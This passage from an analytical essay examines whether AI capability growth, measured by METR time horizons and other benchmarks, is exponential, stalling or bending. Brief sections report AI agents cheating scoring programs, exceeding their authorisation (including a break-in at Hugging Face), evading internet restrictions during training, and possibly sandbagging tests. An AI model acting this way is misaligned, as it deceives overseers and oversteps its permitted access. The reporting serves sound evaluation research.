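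Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next lull is a stall. If n lulls have all ended, and every underlying rate of permanent stalls seemed equally likely beforehand, that chance is 1/(n + 2). Counting all four episodes gives 17%, and counting only the one long lull gives 33%. So few cases give little reason to prefer either of the starting probabilities, 10% for an optimist and 30% for a sceptic, used in the calculation of how much a flat result should change one's mind.

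Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it treats the episodes as independent. All four happened within four years, in the same few companies, while spending on computing power was growing fast. If that growth stopped, they would be a poor guide to what came next. The list also has a selection effect, since it can include only lulls that have ended. A list drawn up during a permanent stall would look just as encouraging.

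A lull can last many years before it ends. In the Nautilus essay, Marcus recalls that enthusiasm for simple neural networks cooled for more than a decade after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of them in 1969. Moore's law shows that a trend can also hold for decades and then slow down. Marcus makes the same point about METR's chart by comparing it to a baby that doubles its weight in four months but will not keep doing so until college.

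He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also object, in Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*, that METR's scale is too arbitrary to support predictions, because a different, equally reasonable set of tasks could have given GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds or 20 minutes. If they are right, the two METR columns cannot be used to refute a critic. But this flaw, like others in the tasks, would produce a false trend only if it grew with each generation of models. The ECI also rose over the same periods.

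What ended each slowdown matters more for a forecast than how many there were. Ordinary models had recovered somewhat by the summer of 2024, but the rapid growth since then came with reasoning models, which made up for the falling returns on larger training runs. A forecast extrapolated from the old method would have been roughly right about that method but would have missed the gains from reasoning. Some modellers treat reasoning as a separate technology whose gains will also level off, and if they are right, keeping up the pace will take another new method. One replacement in four years shows that it can happen, but gives almost no information about how long the next one would take.

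## Can the public record stand still while capabilities rise?

On 8 May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". The chart gained no other reliable point until 20 November, 196 days later. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they tripled in that time without the chart showing it.

Companies kept releasing models during those months, and scores on other tests kept rising. METR's chart stood still mainly because its tasks had become too easy for the best models. Developers also did not release some models, which would leave gaps in even a perfect chart.

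### Five tasks at the top of the scale

To place a model on its scale, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, as Lee explains. Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take a person 16 hours or longer.

Suppose those five tasks take 20 hours each and success follows METR's curve with β = 1. A model with a 20-hour horizon then has a 50% chance on each task, and a model with a 60-hour horizon has a 75% chance. If each task is scored once as a pass or failure and the results are independent, the stronger model completes no more tasks than the weaker one 30% of the time. With 25 such tasks, this would happen only about 4% of the time.

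The shorter tasks help less than one might expect from their number. TH1.1 has 26 tasks between eight and 16 hours. If they all took 11 hours, a model that failed one of them would have a horizon of 275 hours on the same curve (11 × 25/1), compared with 132 hours for two failures and 84 for three. One faulty task could therefore halve the estimate. Such faults are realistic, since METR removed or revised 68 tasks when it built TH1.1.

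Marcus objected that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart only at 50% success, and that the tasks still left plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, which leaves room for one or two more doublings, or four to eight months at the recent pace. METR could have followed the 80% horizon through much of the gap, although it depends more on the choice of curve than the 50% horizon does.

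Faulty tasks become a serious problem when scores reach 95%. If two tasks out of 40 are impossible to pass, even a perfect model scores only 95%, so you can't tell from the score whether a model is perfect or really fails one task in twenty.

The ceiling also weakens the conclusion many people drew in May that AI was advancing rapidly. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes how the Mythos Preview result strengthened a sense that AI systems were becoming more autonomous surprisingly fast. But 16 hours is only 0.4 doublings above the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, well within the noise. Mythos Preview's true horizon may have been much longer, but the 16-hour figure is a lower bound and cannot show that.

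### One model with three horizons

In June, METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model cheats if, for example, it gets the scoring program to report a pass without doing the work. Counting such attempts as successes rather than failures raises the horizon.

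With the lowest value, Sol would have come in just below Opus 4.6, and the chart would have shown no progress from a new flagship. The middle value is 2.1 doublings above 16 hours, and the highest is at least 4.1 doublings above 16 hours. The lowest and highest values differ by 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress if the doubling time is four months.

METR called none of the three estimates robust. Two are far beyond 16 hours, where the suite has almost no tasks. The lowest is within the suite's range, but it counts every cheating attempt as a failure, which assumes that the model could not have done any of those tasks honestly, while counting them all as successes assumes that it could have done every one.

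Models also differ in how often they break rules. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If cheating on METR's tasks varies as much, the scoring rule changes some models' horizons far more than others' and could create a false jump or lull.

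### METR's update of 20 November

Kinniment and colleagues ended the gap with METR's new results for public models. On the new suite, TH2, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) gives these figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and credits The Information.

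A doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days) lies between METR's January values of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so it does not indicate a slowdown or a speed-up.

The figures at the two ends of the gap don't give a reliable growth rate. The first, 16 hours, was a lower bound, and it came from a different suite than the second, a 40-hour work week. The apparent gain between them is 1.3 doublings in about half a year, or one every four and a half months. But when METR last changed suites, one model's horizon moved by 1.2 doublings, almost as much.

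The new results also depend on how long people need for each task, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. Measuring them is expensive, which helps explain why. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that the price of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shocked many academics in 2024 at about $100,000. At $75 an hour, timing three people on a 40-hour task costs $9,000, so 30 such tasks would cost $270,000 in wages, not counting the cost of designing them. Each doubling of the horizon would double those wages, because the tasks would need to be twice as long.

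As with the older suites, errors in these estimates matter most over short periods. Suppose models go from a 10-hour horizon to a 40-hour horizon in 7.2 months, doubling every 3.6 months. If the tasks labelled as 40 hours would really take people only 20, the horizon doubled just once in those 7.2 months. Over the longer period from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra in September 2026, the horizon doubled about every 4.4 months, and halving Astra's horizon would lengthen the doubling time only to 5.0 months.

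The new horizon is also a first check on Ajeya Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026. In January she forecast about 24 hours, and in March more than 100. Astra reached about 40 hours in September. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would be about 85 hours at the end of December, well above her January forecast and somewhat below her March one.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's update also included open-ended tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

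On the design task, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. METR could use none of the designs, so the bar must be lower than what its researchers need. The ratings show that models improved over the year, but they are in words, not numbers, so nobody can use them to calculate a doubling time or tell whether the improvement was faster or slower than in programming.

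Faisal concludes that AI is improving "far slower" at work where success is hard to define. The results support only the weaker claim that models are worse at such work today. Models can do a kind of work poorly while improving at it quickly, as they did with programming in 2024. Few tasks test judgment, so it will be hard to find out soon how fast models are improving at it, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

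### Other tests during the gap

Other tests did register progress while METR's chart stood still, although the conditions of two of them changed along the way.

| Measure | Earlier best score | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 | Scores differ slightly between editions |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026), 30% (July 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% | Two different harnesses |
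| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% | Epoch AI corrected the problems |

The ECI rose by 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives almost the same pace, 16.4 points a year since August 2025. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), compares this with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

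Even the ECI looked nearly flat for part of the gap. The record was 161.3 in April and 162.5 at the end of August, a gain of about one point, compared with five at the earlier pace. Astra then raised the record by 4.5 points within days. Each model's score has a standard error of about three points, so neither the flat summer nor the September jump means much on its own.

The ECI can also be used to estimate the missing horizons. Naam notes that among the models METR had measured, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, 17 points are 3.4 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. This agrees well with the pace METR later found on TH2, but the rule comes from models below METR's ceiling and may not hold above it.

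Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a similar estimate from Anthropic's internal version of the index. According to Naam, Todd put the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours, close to METR's figure of a work week.

One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* puts the best horizon at 17 hours in April 2026 and reports that other studies suggest a much higher figure, 17 weeks or more, since METR's measure reached its limit. At 40 hours a week, 17 weeks is 680 hours, or 5.3 doublings from 17 hours in about six months. METR's result of about one week does not support growth that fast in public models.

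ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, is the best evidence that capabilities grew during the gap. People can solve all of the puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and six weeks later Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, like the scaffold in METR's experiments. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, with features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model.

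OpenAI's launch post reports the 99.9% figure. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and only that figure belongs in a comparison with Opus 5. Using 99.9% would more than double the apparent gain. Software that helps a model use its abilities is real progress for customers, but part of that progress comes from the harness, and a rival model might gain from similar features.

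Epoch AI changed the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark. The best model scored about 5% on the original 50 problems in July 2025. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI published a corrected Tier 4 set with 43 problems. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the corrected set.

The corrections cannot explain a rise that large. If 42% of the original problems had been impossible to pass, solving 5% of the whole set would have meant solving about 9% of the sound problems. But the rise took 14 months, and only the last four came after Mythos Preview joined METR's chart, so it is weak evidence of the pace during the gap.

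These tests now have the same problem as TH1.1. FrontierMath Tier 4, at 98%, can no longer show that a new model is better, and neither can ARC-AGI-3 on the harness with OpenAI's features. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already noted that models quickly pass through the range in which a benchmark can compare them.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports the same problem in measuring horizons on tasks that models do without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra saturated ten of the 37 benchmarks, scoring at least 98% on each, while GPT-5.5 had saturated four. With so many scores near the top, the S-shaped curve fits less well and the horizon estimate becomes less certain.

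### The newest models

By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Hong describes two models as leading the ECI, apparently GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

At its most expensive setting, Fable 5.2 leads the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that the top models are tied at 62 one setting lower. The leading score in September was 58, but Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so the four-point difference does not measure two months of progress.

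Prices can also fall while the top scores are tied. In most of OpenAI's charts, its new models reach about the same best scores as Anthropic's but get to any given level at a much lower price. One Useful Thing describes the same trend over a longer period, with the cost of a correct answer to a GPQA question falling from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a factor of 750. A chart of record scores doesn't show this drop, although a company with a fixed budget can now get far more done.

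Models may also score below their ability. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, and that the new models did slightly worse on one group of biology tests. thezvi worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The slight drop is weak evidence of that, since noise could also produce it. But if sandbagging became common, scores could stay flat while ability grew, and adding harder tasks would not help.

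### When developers hold models back

METR can chart only the models that companies let it test and write about. A developer can therefore cause a lull in the chart by finishing a model and not releasing it.

In the autumn, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Since the problem was the model's behaviour, the decision is not evidence that it lacked ability.

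A company could also cite safety to hide a disappointing model. That seems unlikely here, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of the report. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which is based on how much a model can speed up AI research.

The shelved release barely shows in the record, apart from the skipped version number. At most 85 days passed between the public releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, about as long as the 84 days between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

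Outsiders can sometimes confirm that stronger unreleased models exist. Rodriguez reports that METR saw three unreleased Anthropic models that were better than any public one. Without such access, the best evidence is what companies release during a lull and how good the next models are. The table shows what a four-month doubling time implies for an eight-month lull that starts at a 40-hour record.

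| What happened | New releases during the lull | Horizon of the next strong release |
|---|---|---|
| Developers kept training but held their best models back | None, or only weaker models | 160 hours |
| They stopped all progress for two months, then held models back | None, or only weaker models | 113 hours |
| Growth in capability stopped | Flagship models that fail to beat the record | About 40 hours |

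If companies release their best models and METR finds no gain, that is therefore much stronger evidence of a stall than a lull without releases. Once a strong model appears, one measurement can help distinguish a time horizon of 160 hours from one of 40, two doublings lower. It is little help in distinguishing 160 hours from 113, because half a doubling is less than the standard error of most of METR's estimates. Even after the lull ends, the chart may not show whether developers had paused for two months.

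### When a pause slows capability itself

A company can still use an unreleased model internally, learn from it and train its successor, so holding back a finished model doesn't make the next one worse. A pause in training, however, can delay the successor, and OpenAI announced two such pauses in 2026.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). A pause that delayed all progress by two weeks would leave the horizon about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, a difference too small for METR to detect.

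The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

A ban on using the models could slow research more than a pause in training alone. iXBT reports that OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. These answers suggest that losing the models could slow a company's research considerably, but they are opinions about a hypothetical choice, and nobody has measured how much slower the researchers would work.

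OpenAI's spending figures suggest that the September pause on tool use did not stop research at the company for long. The median researcher used agents worth about $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Either the pause was short or researchers switched to models it did not cover.

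How much a training pause delays the next model depends on what other work continues. If researchers keep designing experiments and preparing data, they can make up part of the lost time later, and a month's pause may delay the next model by less than a month. If every later step has to wait for the halted run, the delay is as long as the pause. It can be longer if the company has to repeat work or cannot later replace the computing time it left unused.

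The public record also depends on what competitors do. By One Useful Thing's count, twenty models have held the lead since GPT-4, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. If one company stops releasing models for two months while another has a stronger one ready, the record still rises on schedule. A pause holds the record back for long only if all the leading developers stop, or if the one that stops was so far ahead that nobody else can pass it during the pause.

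## Is the curve already bending?

An exponential and a curve that will soon level off can look alike for years. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit the second kind of curve at least as well as the first. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid to the measured horizons:

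h = γ · σ(k (t − t₀))

σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for success rates, but here it runs over time. t is a model's release date, k sets how steeply the curve rises, and γ is the ceiling it approaches. t₀ is the inflection point, the date on which the horizon gains the most minutes per day. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid and concluded that its inflection lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues got 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

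Their curve also fits the data more closely, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons are in minutes, so the typical misses (the square roots of those numbers) are about 5 and 18 minutes.

On a logarithmic chart, a sigmoid bends from the beginning. Its growth rate is k(1 − h/γ), where h is the horizon, γ is the ceiling, and k is the initial growth rate, so the rate falls as the horizon approaches the ceiling. At the inflection point, h is half of γ, so the growth rate is half its initial value and the doubling time is twice as long as at the start.

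### The ceiling this implies

The horizon at the inflection is half the ceiling, so doubling it gives a ceiling we can check against later models. On TH1, METR measured a horizon of 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August. A straight line between the two gives 112 minutes at the inflection on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 224 minutes, or 3.7 hours. Refitting the sigmoid to METR's TH1 values gives a similar figure, about 3.5 hours.

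Most of the later measurements come from TH1.1, so the 3.7-hour ceiling needs to be converted to that suite. According to METR (2026), the change of suite raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentages gives a range of 4.1 to 5.7 hours.

| Model | Measured horizon | Implied ceiling on the same suite | Horizon divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
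| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 3.7 hours (TH1) | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 4.1 to 5.7 hours (TH1.1) | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 4.1 to 5.7 hours (TH1.1) | at least 2.8 |

Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and METR had published the model's time horizon before the paper appeared. That estimate alone was too uncertain to settle whether the curve was bending. METR (2026) gave an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Thomas Kwa, who wrote that note, said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

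The Opus 4.6 result is harder to reconcile with the ceiling. The lower end of its interval, 5 hours, is within the range for the ceiling, but even METR's estimate without the public tasks, 7 hours 11 minutes, is above that range. Mythos Preview then scored higher still, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours on a different suite, TH2. A ceiling below six hours is incompatible with these results taken together, unless large errors affected all three models and both suites in the same direction.

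*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, puts the paper first in a list of premature predictions that a trend would flatten. Solar power forecasts come second. Year after year, they predicted that growth would level off, but installations kept growing at the same rate.

### Why the fit looked so good

A fit that minimizes squared errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the longest horizons. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. When both curves are refitted to the TH1 values, the sigmoid gives GPT-4 a horizon of about half a minute, though METR measured 5.4 minutes, and gives GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second, though METR measured two seconds. These misses are more than three and more than eleven doublings on a logarithmic scale, but they add very little to the squared error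 in minutes.

METR's exponential trend line fits the newest models worst. It predicts about 92 minutes for GPT-5 instead of the measured 137, and the four newest models, which all lie above the line, account for about 95% of its squared error. So the line fits poorly mainly because recent progress was faster than the long-run trend, which gives little reason to expect a slowdown.

If the exponential is fitted to minutes, as Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid, its error falls from 340 to about 85. Most of the sigmoid's advantage therefore comes from the method of fitting. The sigmoid still typically misses by 5 minutes and the exponential by 9, but that difference is small compared with the standard error of GPT-5's measurement alone, which is roughly an hour. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two. Ge and colleagues say the comparison is unfair because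 it tests curves fitted in different ways on the data used to fit them.

Still, the measurements did show a flattening. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the TH1 horizon rose from 91 to 162 minutes. That is 0.83 doublings in 217 days, or one every 261 days, which is slower than even the seven-month trend. But if the period ends five days later with Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes, the doubling time is 133 days. In late November 2025, whether the curve appeared to bend depended on whether one model was included, and that model's estimate had a very wide confidence interval.

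### Two technologies, and then what?

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting than the first, because it gives a reason for a plateau. It treats reasoning, the training that o1 introduced, as a separate technology that multiplies what the base model can do:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

b is the capability of base models and r the quality of reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid. For a model without reasoning, r is zero and the bracket equals one. The two parts multiply because reasoning needs a strong base model to work with and then makes it much more useful.

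A hypothetical example shows how such a product can look like an exponential. Suppose a model starts with a horizon of one minute, and each of two technologies eventually multiplies it by 16. Each multiplier follows the curve 1 + 15σ(2(t − c)), where t is in years and c is 2 for the first technology and 4 for the second.

| Year | Factor from the first technology | Factor from the second | Horizon in minutes | Doublings in the past year |
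|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 2.8 | 40 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 15.7 | 8.5 | 134 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 14.2 | 227 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 252 | 0.1 |

By year 4 the first technology can add almost nothing more, and the doubling time has stayed nearly constant for three years only because the second technology took over at the right time. Someone looking back from that point would have good reason to extrapolate a straight line, but by year 6 growth has nearly stopped unless a third technology has arrived.

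Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler product of k sigmoids, with inflections spaced α apart. On a logarithmic scale, each sigmoid climbs at a steady rate until its inflection and then goes flat, so the slope of the product is the number of sigmoids still climbing. With five sigmoids, the growth rate falls from 5 to 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0. Between the first and last inflections, the product behaves like exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), where x is time. It keeps growing until the last inflection, but at a declining rate.

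That describes METR's chart poorly, since the doubling time has shortened since 2019. The "1 +" in the fitted model's bracket avoids the problem, because it means that a technology that has not yet arrived leaves the horizon unchanged. The theorem does show that growth can outlast any single technology and still end once the last one has matured.

The evidence for the fitted version is weak. Its squared error is 204, compared with 2,875 for a version that replaces the two sigmoids with exponentials, and Ge and colleagues conclude that sigmoid growth looks more plausible within their model. But with γ₂ close to zero, the exponential version becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's, which has an error of 340, so it must be able to fit at least that well. It scored so badly because Ge and colleagues fitted these models to the successes and failures on individual tasks, then compared them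 by their errors in minutes.

The model's dates allow a better test. Its inflection points are November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, and its forecast stays close to METR's long-run line until early July 2026, then flattens. Refitting that line gives a time horizon of about 4.4 hours for June 2026. Reasoning would then be at half its final strength and base models nearly at theirs, so the ceiling could be at most about twice the June level, which is roughly 9 hours on TH1 or 10 to 14 hours on TH1.1.

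Mythos Preview had passed that level by May, before the forecast was due to flatten, and Astra's time horizon of a work week is about three times the upper figure. The long-run exponential, which doubles every seven months, was also too low, so these results don't confirm that trend either.

The claim that the trend depends on new technologies arriving in time still stands. Results from later models show that the plateau did not come at the predicted height, but they don't show why. Reasoning may have had more room to improve than the model behind that prediction assumed, or a newer technique may already have taken over, and a chart of horizons looks the same in both cases. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they were right about the fragility.

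The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats that the inflection has already passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. The February paper had described continued exponential growth as plausible. The new title flatly denies it, although the measurements published in between had moved in the other direction.

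The history of air speed records illustrates the two-technology model. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they reached their limits and a better type replaced them. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type. People can anticipate such an end if they understand engines and budgets, but not from the curve alone.

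For that second situation, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. By this rule, if a trend has held for t years, the chance that it ends within the next x years is x/(t + x). Counting seven years since 2019, the essay gets a 22% chance (2/9) that AI's improvement ends within two years. But the four-month pace goes back only to about 2024, so the same formula gives a 50% chance (2/4) that this pace ends within two years. Lindy's law therefore gives much less reason to expect the recent pace to continue than to expect AI to keep improving.

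### Four curves through the same points

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compares growth curves more carefully. Moss uses results on individual tasks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as an exam board does with students and questions. Moss tries four curves for how ability changes over time. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve means the growth rate itself rises. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off.

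All four describe the TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2 about equally well, but their forecasts differ. Moss scored the four on how well they predict data points left out of the fit, and the scores differ by at most about six points, which is too little to choose between them.

| Curve | Month-long tasks | 95% interval | 125-year tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
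| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | | almost never | |

(Some forecasters use a horizon of 125 years as the point at which AI could fully automate programming.)

Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1) applies only to the straight line, because the other curves have no single doubling time. Each interval in the table assumes that its curve is the right one, so none of them covers the possibility that Moss has chosen the wrong curve. For month-long tasks, that possibility matters as much as the uncertainty within the intervals, because the three rising curves reach such tasks at dates that differ by ten months and the fourth never reaches them.

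Models released since then can narrow this down a little. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about 6 hours in December 2025. Doubling every 4.3 months would take the horizon to about 24 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was released, and METR measured about 40 hours for that model. The difference is 0.7 doublings and the task suite changed between the two measurements, so it isn't evidence that growth has become faster than exponential. The 40-hour result counts against a curve that levels off soon, but it is still compatible with a ceiling somewhat below a month.

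In the comments, Kwa pointed out that METR has data going back to 2019. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss repeated the analysis with all the models and found even smaller differences between the curves, about three points. Including the older models also revealed a kink that no single smooth curve follows well. The longer history doesn't settle the question, but it suggests that comparing four smooth curves may be the wrong approach.

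### Faster than exponential

Claims that the curve is bending upwards have had the same problem as claims that it is bending downwards. After GPT-5 came out, one forum post fitted METR's data with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, in this case one in the near future. The hyperbola seemed to fit much better than an exponential, with a total squared error of 0.21 compared with 1.29.

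The post's author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. When a second analyst fitted both curves to the horizons, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, half the hyperbola's. The exponential's advantage was larger when both were fitted to the logarithms. The first author agreed and corrected the post. Six months later, Ge and colleagues compared curves in a similar way and reached the opposite conclusion about the future, which suggests that such comparisons depend little on AI's actual progress.

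The second analyst also found that a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, was almost indistinguishable from an ordinary exponential, and that a sigmoid fitted about as well. Moss tried a curve whose horizon becomes infinite on a particular date, and estimated that date from the data. The estimate barely differed from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contain almost no information about such a date.

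Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, in which separate trends for reasoning and other models did best, used a stricter test. It fitted each curve to the results up to a given date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. A curve with extra parameters therefore gains nothing from fitting noise. Several steadily accelerating curves came close to the winner on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine the growth rate precisely. The eight curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola, and none levels off, so the comparison provides little direct evidence about a plateau, but a curve like Ge and colleagues' could be tested the same way.

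Another argument for acceleration does not rely on curve fitting. METR notes that an AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential, but the argument does not establish when. In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing the one parameter that controls this speed-up moves the predicted arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

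### Can the chart show a bend at all?

On all of these curves, every doubling of task length counts as the same amount of progress. If a doubling is easier at some lengths than at others, steady improvement in the models will look like a bend.

Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks of two to 30 minutes in METR's suite, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI models. Correctly estimated horizons would therefore rise quickly through this range and then slow down at the end of it. On a chart, this would look like acceleration followed by a stall, but neither would reflect a change in how fast the models improve.

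METR's published values are less distorted than this suggests. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match), so the published horizons are in effect ability scores expressed in hours. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of time, and it uses a model's results on every task, so a flat stretch in the middle has little influence.

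The lengths in the 2024 climb, from about four minutes to about 45, are doubtful because they lie mostly in the flat stretch, where Nguyen and Fithian's corrections are largest. But the gain in ability seems to have been real, so the flat stretch is a weaker argument against the 2024 acceleration than it first appears. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's method and METR's give nearly the same curves.

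They warn that there is no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising evenly with task length beyond 30 hours, and that another flat or steep stretch could begin there. METR's TH2 goes well beyond 30 hours. If difficulty rises unusually fast between, say, a week and a month, models could keep improving at the same pace while the horizon seems to stall.

Lewis's more fundamental objection is that no measure of AI capability has equal units, which would be true even of a perfectly estimated ability score. On METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about 6% more of the tasks. The same results therefore form a roughly straight line when plotted as scores and a rapidly steepening curve when plotted as hours.

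Treating every extra minute of time horizon as an equal gain in capability gives strange results. Lewis puts Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719, so the 426-minute gain between them would exceed all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, that gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may reflect how long tasks take people more than how AI is improving. The time a person needs for a task tends to grow exponentially with its difficulty. A child may take minutes to do a multiplication that an adult knows by heart, and most adults would need weeks of study to answer an exam question that takes a doctoral student in mathematics an hour. If so, steady gains in AI ability would be enough to produce exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

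He also offers a possible explanation for the 2024 acceleration. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks comes from SWAA, a set of 66 very small software tasks, and most of the others come from HCAST. If HCAST separates strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would look faster once models had moved on from SWAA. The ECI could have a similar flaw, in which case the two charts would agree because they share a distortion. The benchmarks added to it from 2024 on separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, and they concentrate on reasoning, where the new models were strong.

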